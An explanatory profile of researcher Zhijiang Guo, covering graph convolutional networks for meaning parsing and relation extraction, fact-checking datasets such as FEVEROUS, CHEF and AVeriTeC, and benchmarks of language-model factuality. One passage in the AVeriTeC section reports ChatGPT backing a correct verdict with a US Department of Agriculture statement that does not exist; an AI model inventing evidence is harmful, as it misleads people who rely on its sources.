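# Zhijiang Guo: career and research, from graph-based language processing to fact-checking and language models

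## Who is Zhijiang Guo, and what did he work on as a doctoral student?

Zhijiang Guo (郭志江) is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that analyse and produce human language. He took his first degree at Sun Yat-sen University and his doctorate, in 2020, at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), where Wei Lu supervised him. According to his home page, he spent 2019–2020 as a visiting student at the University of Edinburgh with Shay Cohen and Giorgio Satta. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge and later a senior researcher at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. He moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) in spring 2025 and is an assistant professor there.

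In *Prospective Students and Visitors*, a page for applicants to his research group, Guo says he worked on semantics early in his career, studying how to derive a formal representation of meaning from text and how to use it in other tasks. His main doctoral papers fit that description and share the premise that a program can handle a sentence better as a graph than as a string of words.

### Sentences as graphs

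A graph is a set of nodes with links between them. A dependency tree is a graph that links each word in a sentence to the word it grammatically depends on. In "The drug did not relieve the pain", "drug" depends on "relieve" as its subject, and "pain" depends on it as its object. "Did" and "not" also depend on "relieve", and each "the" depends on its noun. "Drug" and "pain" are five places apart in the sentence but only two links apart in the tree. Such short paths make dependency trees attractive for relation extraction, the task of finding which relation, if any, a text states between two named things.

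Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) follows the wording less closely, recording the meaning of a sentence as concepts joined by labelled relations. The graph for the example would contain the act of relieving, the drug, the pain and a minus sign for the negation, but not the articles or "did". In longer sentences, one concept is often in several relations and so has several parents, which a tree does not allow.

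To compute with such structures Guo used the graph convolutional network (GCN), a neural network that updates the vector of each node by combining the vectors of its neighbours. Its update rule is

$$h_i^{(l)} = \rho\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{ij}\,W^{(l)}h_j^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes, and $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector (a list of numbers) for node $i$ after layer $l$. The starting vector $h_i^{(0)}$ represents the word itself. $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise; each node usually has a link to itself as well. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ and the vector $b^{(l)}$ hold weights that training adjusts, and $\rho$ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After one layer, the vector for "drug" includes information from "relieve". After two, it also includes information from "not" and "pain". With $L$ layers,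 information travels at most $L$ links. Much of Guo's doctoral work deals with this limit or with the choice of $A$.

### Building the graph

In *Better Transition-Based AMR Parsing with a Refined Search Space*, Guo and Lu (2018) built a parser that reads a sentence from left to right and assembles its AMR graph, which represents the sentence's meaning. It builds the graph through small actions, such as putting a word on a stack, turning it into a concept, drawing a labelled link between the top of the stack and the next item in line, or discarding an item. The parser has nine types of action, and at each step a neural network scores the ones that the current state permits.

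The parser has too many permitted actions to choose from. Because a concept may have several parents, the parser must keep it on the stack after the first link in case another parent turns up, and nearly half of the possible actions stay available while it does. Guo and Lu therefore trained the parser on a simplified "compact" graph. It merges the nodes behind a name such as "United Kingdom" into one, forbids cycles, allows only one link between any two concepts, and bars certain concepts from having children or a second parent. Merging reduced the number of actions by 9% on average. The restrictions changed little, because 95% of the training graphs in one standard corpus already met them.

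They also changed how words were aligned with concepts. Training the parser requires a record of which word each concept came from, and parsers at the time took this from a separate program. The usual program, which works by fixed rules, left 11.1% of the concepts in the newest corpus without a word. A hybrid of rules and statistical alignment reduced that to 3.4%.

The standard measure for AMR parsers, Smatch, compares the parser's graph with one that a human annotator drew. It is a kind of F1 score, which most of the work below also uses. Precision $P$ is the share of a system's answers that are right, recall $R$ is the share of the right answers that the system finds, and $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. Papers usually multiply it by 100. On the full test set of the oldest of three corpora, the parser scored 68.3, just above the previous best of 68.1. On the two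 newer corpora, it scored 68.7 and 69.8, well below the 73.7 and 74.4 of a more elaborate parser by Chunchuan Lyu and Ivan Titov.

The new aligner contributed more to the gain on these full test sets than the smaller search space did. On the newest corpus, removing the restrictions on the graph lowered the score by 0.9 points, while going back to the old aligner lowered it by 3.5. The parser still did poorly on negation, scoring 48 on the same corpus. Guo and Lu suspected that it misses prefixes such as "un-" because it works on whole words.

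*AMR Parsing as Sequence-to-Graph Transduction* broke the record in May 2019, reporting 70.2 on the oldest corpus and 76.3 on the newest. Researchers were still working on alignment in 2022, when Drozdov, Zhou and colleagues, in *Inducing and Using Alignments for Transition-based AMR Parsing*, replaced the rule-based pipeline with a neural aligner and trained the parser on a range of possible alignments instead of a single guess. Guo and Lu had outscored the parser that Damonte, Cohen and Satta presented in *An Incremental Parser for Abstract Meaning Representation* (2016). Two of the three later hosted Guo during his year in Edinburgh.

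### From graph to text, with deeper networks

The next paper runs the other way, from a finished AMR graph to a sentence. Guo wrote it with Yan Zhang, who contributed equally, Zhiyang Teng and Lu. Large graphs call for many layers, since each layer carries information only one link further, yet earlier researchers had found that plain GCNs worked best with just two. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Densely Connected Graph Convolutional Networks for Graph-to-Sequence Learning*, got round this by giving each layer the outputs of all earlier layers, an idea they took from image recognition. In the update rule, the neighbour's vector $h_u^{(l-1)}$ gives way to

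$$g_u^{(l)} = [x_u;\,h_u^{(1)};\,\dots;\,h_u^{(l-1)}]$$

where $x_u$ is the starting vector of node $u$ and the semicolons mean that the vectors stand end to end. A late layer thus still has the word itself in front of it, along with what every shorter radius contributed. To keep the network small, each layer adds only a thin slice: with starting vectors of 300 numbers and three layers, each layer produces 100.

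Two additions to the graph also help. Each relation label becomes a node, so the network treats labels and concepts alike, and a global node is linked to every other node.

The most important comparison is between networks of different depths, scored by BLEU, which rates output from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human-written sentence. On development data, a GCN with two older remedies for the problems of depth peaked at 22.0 with nine layers and fell to 19.4 with eighteen; with 27, its training did not converge. The densely connected network rose from 22.9 with nine layers to 25.5 with 36. When Guo and colleagues removed all the dense connections, the 36-layer network did not train at all. The advantage of the densely connected network was small for graphs of up to 30 nodes and grew with graph size, which is consistent with the benefit coming from distant nodes.

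On the larger AMR test set, a single model scored 27.6 according to the paper's text and 27.9 according to its results table. Most of the comparisons in the text use the lower number. Both scores are higher than the 23.3 of a gated graph network with about 50% more parameters. In translation from English to German, with a dependency tree as input, the model scored 19.0, compared with 16.7 for the gated graph network.

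In one example, the reference sentence reports that North Korean officials continue global trade in technology for weapons of mass destruction, including instructions for making missiles. The dense network kept the words "technology" and "instructions", but both shallower networks dropped them, so their sentences described trade in the weapons themselves rather than in know-how.

### Attention in place of pruning

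Relation extraction has the opposite problem, because the tree contains too much. Most words in a long sentence are irrelevant to how two names are related, but a GCN still mixes them in. Earlier systems therefore pruned the tree with fixed rules. The strongest, by Yuhao Zhang, Peng Qi and Christopher Manning, kept the path between the two names and any word within $K$ links of it.

In "The drug did not relieve the pain", the path from "drug" to "pain" runs only through "relieve". With $K=0$, the network receives "drug relieve pain", without the negation. Training can't recover it, because the pruning happens before the network runs. Setting $K=1$ keeps "not", which hangs directly from "relieve", but also keeps "did" and both articles. The right value of $K$ also varies from sentence to sentence.

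Guo, Zhang and Lu (2019), in *Attention Guided Graph Convolutional Networks for Relation Extraction*, dropped the rule. Their network (AGGCN) starts from the full tree and then replaces the fixed zeros and ones in $A$ with learned weights between all pairs of words:

$$\tilde{A}^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(HW_t^{Q})(HW_t^{K})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

$H$ is a table whose rows are the word vectors from the previous layer, and $d$ is the length of those vectors. $W_t^{Q}$ and $W_t^{K}$ are learned matrices that produce two different versions of each word's vector. The product compares the first version of every word with the second version of every word, and $\top$ is the transpose, which gives the tables matching dimensions for multiplication. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the numbers in a moderate range, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The network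 computes several of these weight matrices, called heads, in parallel, and $t$ is the index of each head. The best settings used two or three heads.

In an invented example, the row for "drug" might be 0.30 for "not", 0.30 for "relieve", 0.20 for "pain", 0.10 for "drug" itself and 0.10 for the other three words together. Then "not" affects "drug" in a single layer, even though they are two links apart in the tree, and the articles have almost no influence. This method, which Guo and colleagues call soft pruning, can reduce a word's influence without removing the word.

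The first block of the network still uses the ordinary tree links, so the word vectors already carry grammatical information when the second block computes attention from them. Each resulting weight matrix feeds its own densely connected GCN, another layer merges the results, and a classifier picks the relation from the vectors for the sentence and the named entities.

In the paper's own example, a medical text reports that tumours with the L858E mutation in the gene EGFR showed a partial response to the drug gefitinib. The correct label is "sensitivity". The words "partial response" lie outside the pruned tree even at $K=1$, and the pruned model predicted "response". AGGCN, which uses the whole tree, predicted the correct label.

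The scores against the pruned GCN are these:

| Test | Pruned GCN | Attention-guided GCN |
|---|---|---|
| TACRED, 41 relation types (F1) | 66.4 | 68.2 (mean of five runs) |
| SemEval, 9 relation types (F1) | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| Drug, gene and mutation, five labels (accuracy) | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Drug and mutation, five labels (accuracy) | 73.6 | 77.4 |

For the medical tests, the table shows the best result from three pruning distances. On TACRED and SemEval, both systems add a recurrent network that processes the words in order. Without that network, the lead on TACRED was 1.1 points.

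The TACRED score differs between versions of the paper. The version for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference in July 2019 gives 69.0. Guo and colleagues explain in a revision that this score came from one model trained with the default random seed. Four more seeds brought the mean to 68.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The latest version uses the mean in its text, and the mean is the better figure to quote. The revised table still lists 69.0, but the precision and recall beside it, 73.1 and 64.2, combine to about 68.4.

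The choice of version also affects the paper's main argument. Guo and his co-authors also ran their network on pruned trees, and with $K=1$ it scored 67.9. The full tree looks clearly better if its score is 69.0, but if it is 68.2, the lead is only 0.3, less than the spread between seeds. So on TACRED there is decent evidence that the new network beat the old one, but very little that keeping the whole tree was the reason. Removing the attention layer lowered the score by 1.3 points and removing the dense connections lowered it by 1.0, which suggests that most of the gain came from the architecture. The results on medical texts, where a relation often spans several sentences, are better evidence for the full tree, although there too the competing systems differ in more than the pruning.

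### Graphs that the model infers

AGGCN still needs a parser to supply the first tree. In 2020 Guo and his colleagues developed a model that infers the graph itself. Guoshun Nan, who was also in Lu's group, shared first authorship.

The setting was whole documents, where no single tree covers the text. Nan, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning with Latent Structure Refinement for Document-Level Relation Extraction*, give an example about Yulia Tymoshenko. No sentence states her citizenship. A reader has to gather that she works with a man called Lutsenko, that he manages internal affairs, and that this is a Ukrainian authority. Earlier systems joined the sentences by hand-written rules or by linking expressions that refer to the same person. Latent Structure Refinement (LSR) treats the links as a hidden variable and gives every pair of nodes a score,

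$$s_{ij} = \tanh(W_p u_i)^{\top}\,W_b\,\tanh(W_c u_j)$$

where $u_i$ and $u_j$ are the vectors of the two nodes, the three $W$ matrices are learned, and $\tanh$ squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The nodes are the named things, their individual mentions, and the words on the grammatical paths between mentions in a sentence.

A high score makes a link likely, but the links must also form a tree. There are too many possible trees to list, so the model uses Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem, which sums over all of them by inverting one matrix, to compute the probability that a given link belongs to the tree. These probabilities replace $A$ in a densely connected GCN, which updates the node vectors. The model then computes a new tree from the updated vectors and repeats the process. Two rounds worked best, and more led to overfitting.

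DocRED, the main test, has 96 relation types, and more than 40% of its facts require reading several sentences. Using word vectors from BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text, LSR reached an F1 of 59.05, the best result at the time. BERT without a graph scored 53.20. With older, fixed word vectors, LSR scored 54.18, and a version of AGGCN adapted to documents scored 51.45. Removing the inferred structure from LSR lowered its score on development data by 3.26 points, far more than removing any other part.

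Nan and colleagues also looked at why AGGCN did worse. In a passage about Japan and the Second World War, AGGCN's attention weights were nearly even, with most close to 0.11 and the highest at 0.27. Soft pruning has little effect when every word gets about the same weight, so this finding qualifies the earlier paper. LSR's weights shifted between rounds, and the weight on "Japan" rose from 0.09 to 0.41. But this is only one example, and in the same passage LSR focused on "New Ireland" and predicted a relation that does not exist.

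On a collection of medical texts about chemicals and diseases, LSR scored 61.2, below an earlier system's 63.6. Nan and colleagues traced this to LSR's remaining dependence on an off-the-shelf parser to pick out the path words, because the parser did poorly on biomedical language. When they stopped selecting path words and had the model build its graph over all the words in the document, the score rose to 64.8.

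*Learning Latent Forests for Medical Relation Extraction* (2020), a companion paper with Shay Cohen from Guo's Edinburgh year, addresses that weakness. Guo, Nan and colleagues argue that low parsing accuracy in the medical domain passes errors on to the relation extractor. Others had tried to reduce the problem by using a forest, a set of alternative parses kept in case the top one is wrong, but the forest still came from a parser. Guo and his co-authors had the model induce the forest from the text while learning the task. According to Guo and colleagues (2020), their code adapts the AGGCN program and includes the densely connected network.

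### What pretrained language models changed

All of these scores are now out of date, and the DocRED results hint at why. BERT without a graph beat every earlier graph-based system in the comparison, the best of which scored 51.82. A model like BERT weighs every word in a passage against every other, and it has been trained on enough text to learn much of the grammar that a parser used to supply. In 2020, adding an inferred graph still raised BERT's score by almost six points.

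Graph encoders were still in use in 2022, when *Supporting Medical Relation Extraction via Causality-Pruned Semantic Dependency Forest* built on Guo's densely connected network. But the specialised architecture became harder to justify as general models improved, and this now holds for parsing too. *Evaluation of Finetuned LLMs in AMR Parsing* (2025) takes large language models, which are networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language, and tests them as AMR parsers after some further training.

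Relation extraction identifies what a text states without checking whether it is true, and none of the doctoral papers addresses that question.

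## How did he come to fact-checking, and what did he help to build?

Guo took up that question after his doctorate, as a postdoctoral researcher in Andreas Vlachos's group at Cambridge in 2021 and 2022. He worked on automated fact-checking, which means using software to select claims, find evidence about them and judge whether the evidence supports them. The European Research Council funded the post through a fact-checking project named AVeriTeC.

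Vlachos had been working on fact-checking since at least 2014, when he and Sebastian Riedel proposed treating it as a chain of language-processing tasks. In 2018 he helped create FEVER, a set of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Michael Schlichtkrull, another postdoc on the project, shares first authorship with Guo on two of the main papers from these years.

### A framework for the field

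One of the two, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), came out in a journal in 2022 and divides fact-checking into three stages. Its opening example is Donald Trump's statement in a 2020 debate that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Obama and Biden had brought back none. Claim detection picks this out as a statement worth checking. Evidence retrieval finds the job figures for both presidencies. Claim verification compares them with the statement and produces a verdict and a justification for it.

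The justification matters here because the job numbers depend on where the count begins, which a reader who saw only the verdict would not know. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact rated the statement false. It credited Trump with about 450,000 jobs before the pandemic, and Obama and Biden with 916,000 if the count starts at the recovery from the Great Recession.

Guo and his co-authors prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself. Most systems treat some source as reliable, such as Wikipedia or search engine results. They retrieve evidence from that source and count a claim as correct if it agrees with the evidence. If the source is wrong, a system that works as intended can still endorse a false claim. Guo and his co-authors list untrustworthy and conflicting sources among the open problems.

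Claims that are true but misleading are another open problem. In a February 2023 article from the University of Cambridge Department of Computer Science and Technology, Vlachos gives the example of someone who says "I have never lost a game of chess" but has never played one.

### Checking claims against Wikipedia

Rami Aly, Guo and six colleagues built *FEVEROUS* (2021), Guo's first dataset at Cambridge. It kept Wikipedia as the trusted source, but the evidence for a claim could be sentences, table cells or both. Earlier large datasets had mostly used sentences, although many facts on Wikipedia appear only in tables. *FEVEROUS* contains 87,026 claims, each labelled as supported, refuted or not enough information.

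A system has to find the evidence as well as give the verdict. The baseline, a simple system that the team supplied for comparison, got both right for 18% of the claims. The team also ran a shared task, a public competition on a common test set, and the winner scored 27%. Systems in 2021 evidently found it hard to pick out the right few cells and sentences from all of Wikipedia.

People wrote the FEVEROUS claims specifically for the dataset, starting from Wikipedia. This controls the claims' difficulty and guarantees that evidence exists, which may not be true of rumours and campaign speeches. Systems may also learn the habits of the people who wrote the claims. Guo and colleagues note in their survey that models trained on the original FEVER had largely based their predictions on telltale words in the claims.

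### Claims in Chinese

CHEF (2022) contains about 10,000 real claims in Chinese, on topics from politics to public health, with evidence from the internet. At the time, most fact-checking research covered only English. Guo built it with five others, including Xuming Hu, who shares first authorship with him and became a regular collaborator.

The paper also introduces a way to train the two later stages together. Usually one program picks the evidence and a second one, trained separately, gives the verdict. CHEF's system treats the choice of evidence as a hidden variable, much as Guo's last doctoral models treated the links in a graph. In general form,

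$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid c)\,p(y\mid c,z)$$

where $c$ is the claim with its documents, $z$ is one possible selection of sentences from them, and $y$ is the verdict. Training raises the probability of the correct verdict, and with it the weight of the selections that lead there. The verdict thus gives the program feedback on which sentences were useful.

In *Do We Need Language-Specific Fact-Checking Models?* (2024), Caiqi Zhang, Guo and Vlachos tested the simpler approach of translating Chinese claims into English and using an English system. On CHEF, translation-based methods and multilingual models such as GPT-4 did worse than a system built for Chinese. The researchers also wrote a harder version of the test, in which each item shares most of its words with an original but has the opposite label. The Chinese system did better there too, though it still made many mistakes. The result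 applies to models of GPT-4's generation, and stronger multilingual models have appeared since.

### AVeriTeC

The project's central dataset, *AVeriTeC*, responds to faults in earlier ones, including Guo's own. Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) identify three faults in collections of real claims: some claims make no sense without the article they came from, some verdicts do not follow from the evidence supplied, and some evidence appeared only after the claim, such as a document from March supplied for a claim from January. A system that learns from later documents may just be finding the answer that journalists have since published, which will not exist when a new rumour starts to spread. The paper's comparison of datasets classes FEVEROUS as synthetic and faults CHEF for missing context and later evidence.

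The team started with 8,000 articles by fact-checking organisations and removed duplicates and pages that no longer opened. Annotators from the company Appen then worked on each claim. One extracted it from the article and rewrote it so that it made sense without the article. For instance, "We have 21 million unemployed young men and women" became a claim about Nigeria. Another annotator turned the journalist's reasoning into questions, answered them from web pages and gave a verdict. A third, who saw the questions and answers but not the article, gave an independent verdict and wrote a justification. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and if they differed again, the team dropped the claim. This left 4,568 claims from 50 organisations, with an average of 2.6 questions each.

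The annotation guidelines use the example of a claim that Joe Biden's lead had disappeared in Nevada, Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania on 11 November 2020. The annotator asked which media organisations projected that Biden would win each state. Nine projected a win in Nevada and Pennsylvania, including the Associated Press and Fox News. Only those two projected a win in Arizona, and none did in Georgia. The verdict is "refuted", with the justification that many organisations expected Biden to win in Nevada, Arizona and Pennsylvania.

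The reasoning and its two weaknesses are easy to see. The questions are about projections, although the claim is about a lead, and they don't settle the part about Georgia. The guidelines address the second weakness by counting a whole claim as refuted if one part is refuted and another lacks evidence.

AVeriTeC has a fourth verdict besides "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". It is "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking", for claims like the one Vlachos's chess player makes. In November 2020, the US politician Morgan Griffith said that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to about 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The claim gets the fourth verdict because it leaves out the rise.

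To keep out later evidence, the annotators used a search tool that showed only pages dated before the claim, and they could not cite the fact-checking article itself. The team also ordered the data by time, so that systems train on older claims and are tested on newer ones. Later evidence could still get in, because Google sometimes misdates pages, and when annotators could not date a claim they used the date of the fact-checking article, which may be days later. In the development set, which researchers use for tuning, about 6% of the answers came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had covered the same claim earlier.

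### How far the annotators agreed

A second group of annotators repeated the questions, answers and verdicts for 100 claims. The measure of agreement is

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of claims on which the annotators agree and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The paper reports κ = 0.619, using a version that sets $P_e$ to one divided by the number of labels, here 1/4. Working backwards, the annotators agreed on about 71% of the claims.

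Another common version estimates chance agreement from how often people actually use each label. Most AVeriTeC claims are refuted, so this estimate is higher and κ drops to 0.503. Schlichtkrull and his co-authors argue that the first version suits unbalanced data better. Whichever version is used, people with the same instructions and plenty of time reached different verdicts on nearly three claims in ten.

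The imbalance arises because journalists mostly pick dubious claims to check. All the claims are in English, and more than 40% concern the United States.

### The scoring rule

The imbalance also makes plain accuracy a poor measure. In the development set 61% of the claims are refuted, so a program that always answered "refuted" would score 61%. *ClaimCheck* (2025) compares systems on the same claims. GPT-4o without any evidence reached only 53.2% accuracy, and the best system, HerO, reached 75.2%.

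AVeriTeC therefore gives credit for a verdict only when the evidence is good enough. The difficulty is that two people can establish the same fact with different questions and different web pages, so an exact comparison with the annotators' evidence would fail. The scoring program uses METEOR instead, a measure of how closely the wording of two texts matches, and looks for the best pairing between the system's question-answer pairs and the reference ones:

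$$u=\frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\sigma}\,\sum_{i=1}^{m}s\big(r_i,\,g_{\sigma(i)}\big)$$

Here $r_1,\dots,r_m$ are the reference pairs and $g_1,g_2,\dots$ are the system's pairs, of which at most ten count. $s$ is the METEOR similarity, and $\sigma$ matches each reference pair with a different system pair. A reference pair without a match adds nothing to the sum. The system gets the point for a claim if $u$ is at least 0.25 and the verdict is right, and nothing otherwise.

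Suppose there are two reference pairs. The system's first pair has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to them, and its second has 0.3 and 0.1. Matching the first pair to the first reference and the second to the second gives 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, while swapping the references gives 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The program divides the larger sum by two, so $u$ = 0.35, which is high enough for the verdict to count.

The paper's baseline scored 15% under this rule. It scored 49% when given the annotators' evidence, so it was weak at judging evidence and even weaker at finding it. In a sample of 20 claims, Google searches using the claim and the baseline's questions found useful evidence for nine. Searches using the annotators' questions would have found it for 16, so a large part of the difficulty was asking the right questions.

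Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested ChatGPT without a search engine. When they asked about the vitamins in a cup of dandelion greens, it gave the correct verdict but supported it with a US Department of Agriculture statement that does not exist. The AVeriTeC rule protects only partly against such invented evidence, because it compares a system's answers with the reference answers and never with the pages the system cites. Guo later built tests for the factual reliability of language models, including Pinocchio and FaStFact.

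The same rule has a more basic weakness, which appears when it is used to score human annotators. The question-answer pairs from the two rounds of annotation had an average similarity of only 0.22, below the cutoff of 0.25. Often the annotators had reached the same verdict using different evidence. To establish how much South Africans drink, for example, one used the country's rank in Africa and the other used litres per person. The authors acknowledge that the rule can penalise valid alternatives, and they recommend human evaluation as more reliable.

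### The shared tasks

In 2024 the team ran a competition on AVeriTeC with 1,215 new test claims. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which Guo co-wrote with eleven others, reports that 18 of the 21 submissions beat the baseline. The organisers supplied an average of 955 documents per claim to spare teams the cost of web searches.

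| System | AVeriTeC score |
|---|---|
| TUDA_MAI (winner) | 63% |
| HUMANE | 57% |
| CTU AIC | 50% |
| Baseline | 11% |

The winner used the language model GPT-4o to write questions, answer them and give the verdict. It scored 73% on refuted claims but only 19% on conflicting or cherry-picked ones and 12% on those without enough evidence. Several teams ignored the two rarer verdicts, which lowers a score only slightly when about two-thirds of the claims are refuted.

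One reason to treat the 63% with care is that, for some claims, the documents the organisers supplied included articles in which journalists had already fact-checked the same claim. AVeriTeC was designed to prevent this, and the organisers later released a cleaned collection. It is unclear how much the leak helped.

The other reason is that the automatic evidence score had almost no correlation with the ratings participants gave a sample of the evidence by hand. The correlation was 0.005 for how much of the reference evidence a system had covered, and the highest was 0.117, for repetition. In one case a system's evidence contradicted the reference with different numbers but still scored well because the wording was similar. The sample was small, and both methods ranked the teams in much the same order. So the competition probably separates good systems from bad ones, but the percentages don't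 reliably show how often a system finds sound evidence.

Under new rules for the 2025 round, teams could use only open language models and had to check each claim in under a minute, as Yejun Yoon and colleagues explain in *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025). A language model also replaced word matching as the way to judge how much of the reference evidence a system had recovered, so scores from the two years are not comparable. Guo did not co-write the second overview.

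### Images and charts

AVeriTeC's annotators discarded every claim that depended on a picture, a video or a recording. Meanwhile, Guo worked with Hu on MR2, a 2023 dataset of rumours with images, and with the Cambridge group on a survey of fact-checking beyond text. AVerImaTeC (2025), by Rui Cao, Zifeng Ding, Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, applies the AVeriTeC method to 1,297 real claims that combine text and images. It keeps the question-and-answer format and the limit on dates, and its annotators agreed more closely on verdicts (κ = 0.742).

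Drchal (2026) points out in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* that the verdict on these claims also depends on what the image contains, whether someone has edited it and whether it appears in its proper context. For example, a genuine photograph of a flood can accompany a false claim about where it happened.

A competition on the new dataset followed. Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* that six teams entered the final phase and all beat the baseline. HUMANE, the runner-up in 2024, won with a score of 0.5455. As before, a verdict counted only if the evidence passed a threshold. Guo helped to build the dataset but did not co-write this overview.

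ClimateViz (2025), which Guo wrote with Ruiran Su, Jiasheng Si and Janet Pierrehumbert, pairs 49,862 claims about climate with 2,896 scientific charts. A system has to decide whether the chart supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. The best models in the study, among them Gemini 2.5, were right on 76% to 78% of the claims when they gave only a label, while people scored around 90%. The system receives the chart with the claim, so it does not have to do the search for evidence that makes AVeriTeC hard.

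### The FEVER workshop

Guo has kept his link with the Cambridge group since leaving his post there. Researchers in the field present their systems at the FEVER workshop, which is named after the 2018 dataset and hosted the AVeriTeC competitions. *The Eighth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop* (2025) lists him as an organiser, by then affiliated with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He is also one of the ten editors of the *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026), from the March 2026 meeting in Rabat. The ten include all eight FEVEROUS authors.

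## How did he move from checking people's claims to checking language models?

Guo changed subject at roughly the same time as he changed employer. After Cambridge he became a senior researcher at Noah's Ark Lab, the AI laboratory of the Chinese technology company Huawei. His page for applicants gives no dates for the job, but the affiliations on his papers suggest it probably began in 2023 or 2024. *Do Large Language Models Know about Facts?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) lists him at Cambridge in October 2023. *CtrlA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), first posted in May 2024, lists him at Huawei in a revised version. He may have moved before October 2023, because his fact-checking post covered 2021 and 2022, and researchers often keep an old affiliation on work they began under it. The Huawei job had ended by the time he joined the Guangzhou university in spring 2025.

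Guo worked with several colleagues more than once. Xuming Hu, who had built CHEF with him, led the 2023 paper. Rongwu Xu and Zehan Qi led a survey in 2024 and also worked with Guo on DebateQA (2026), a test that uses questions with no single right answer. It is listed on his ACL Anthology author page, *Zhijiang Guo*. Haochen Tan worked with him on two ways of judging long answers, FaStFact and the earlier ProxyQA, which appears among the talks on Underline's *Zhijiang Guo*. Guo is last author, usually the senior position, on Pinocchio and FaStFact, which fits his statement that he mentored more than ten students at Cambridge and Huawei.

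Guo moved from checking people's claims to studying the factuality of language models, the degree to which what they write agrees with established facts. Checking a politician's claim mostly involves finding evidence about one finished sentence. A language model's answer can run to fifty sentences and may draw on both the vast amount of text used to train it and documents supplied with the question. Guo and his colleagues therefore studied what models have stored, how they use documents, and how to score long answers.

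### What the model has stored

To build Pinocchio, the benchmark in the 2023 paper, Hu, Guo and their co-authors took claims from existing fact-checking datasets, including FEVEROUS and CHEF, and hired students to rewrite them as questions. A fact-checking system would look for evidence on each claim, but a model tested on Pinocchio gets only the question and has to answer "yes", "no" or "not sure enough" from memory. One question, for which the right answer is "no", is whether petrol prices had risen 99% since Obama took office, the largest increase since Carter.

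The 20,713 questions test seven abilities. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best model in the study overall, when given three worked examples. The last column, calculated from the paper's label counts, shows the accuracy of a program that always gives the most common answer in that group.

| Ability | Source of the claims | Questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Commonest answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
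| Combining several facts | FEVER | 3,332 | 53.6 | 33.3 |
| Facts from tables and text | FEVEROUS | 3,944 | 44.8 | 49.5 |
| Resisting deceptive edits | Symmetric, FM2 | 1,736 | 67.4 | 53.1 |
| Facts that change over time | VitaminC | 3,296 | 37.4 | 57.6 |
| Claims that spread online | PolitiFact | 3,582 | 50.4 | 55.5 |
| Health and science | PubHealth, SciFact | 2,608 | 38.7 | 44.3 |
| Facts in 27 languages | XFact, CHEF | 2,215 | 41.3 | 38.3 |

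GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than the one-answer program on four of the seven. Averaged over four ways of asking, its accuracy on the whole benchmark was 47.0%, compared with 41.4% for a program that always answered "no". The model could still tell the answers apart to some extent, since its F1 was 44.8, while the one-answer program would get about 20 when averaged over the three possible answers.

The model did better on outdated facts than on updated ones, as expected if its training text stopped at a certain date. Its scores also fell when questions required more facts or when the evidence was in tables. When it had to choose among six degrees of truth instead of three answers, its score fell by almost 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that models lack factual knowledge and rely on spurious correlations, and they call this "a critical bottleneck for realizing trustworthy artificial intelligence".

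Some of the shortfall may come from the design. In FEVER, "not enough information" means that Wikipedia did not settle the claim, so a model that had learned the answer elsewhere would be marked wrong for giving it. The VitaminC claims come from edits to Wikipedia articles, so whether one is true can depend on the version of the article, and the model is shown neither version. Labelling errors matter less, since two of the authors checked 210 questions and judged 92.4% of the labels correct.

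These scores are out of date because the models in the study are several generations old. Guo later worked on a separate problem, training models to admit when they don't know an answer instead of guessing.

### What the model does with documents

The obvious remedy for gaps in a model's memory is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means having the model answer with the help of documents fetched for the question. But the documents may disagree with the model or with one another. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey that Guo co-wrote, sort these disagreements into three kinds:

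- **Context-memory conflict:** a model remembers one prime minister, but the news article it receives names a successor.
- **Inter-context conflict:** two retrieved pages give different populations for the same town.
- **Intra-memory conflict:** a model names one city when asked for a country's capital, and another when the same question comes in different words.

When a document contradicts a model's memory, neither consistently prevails. Models tend to accept a coherent and persuasive document, but they also favour evidence that agrees with what they learned in training. No single policy is right in every case, because a model should rely on the document if its memory is out of date, but on its memory if the document contains misinformation. Many proposed remedies assume one of these cases, and most of the experiments behind them used conflicts that researchers had made up.

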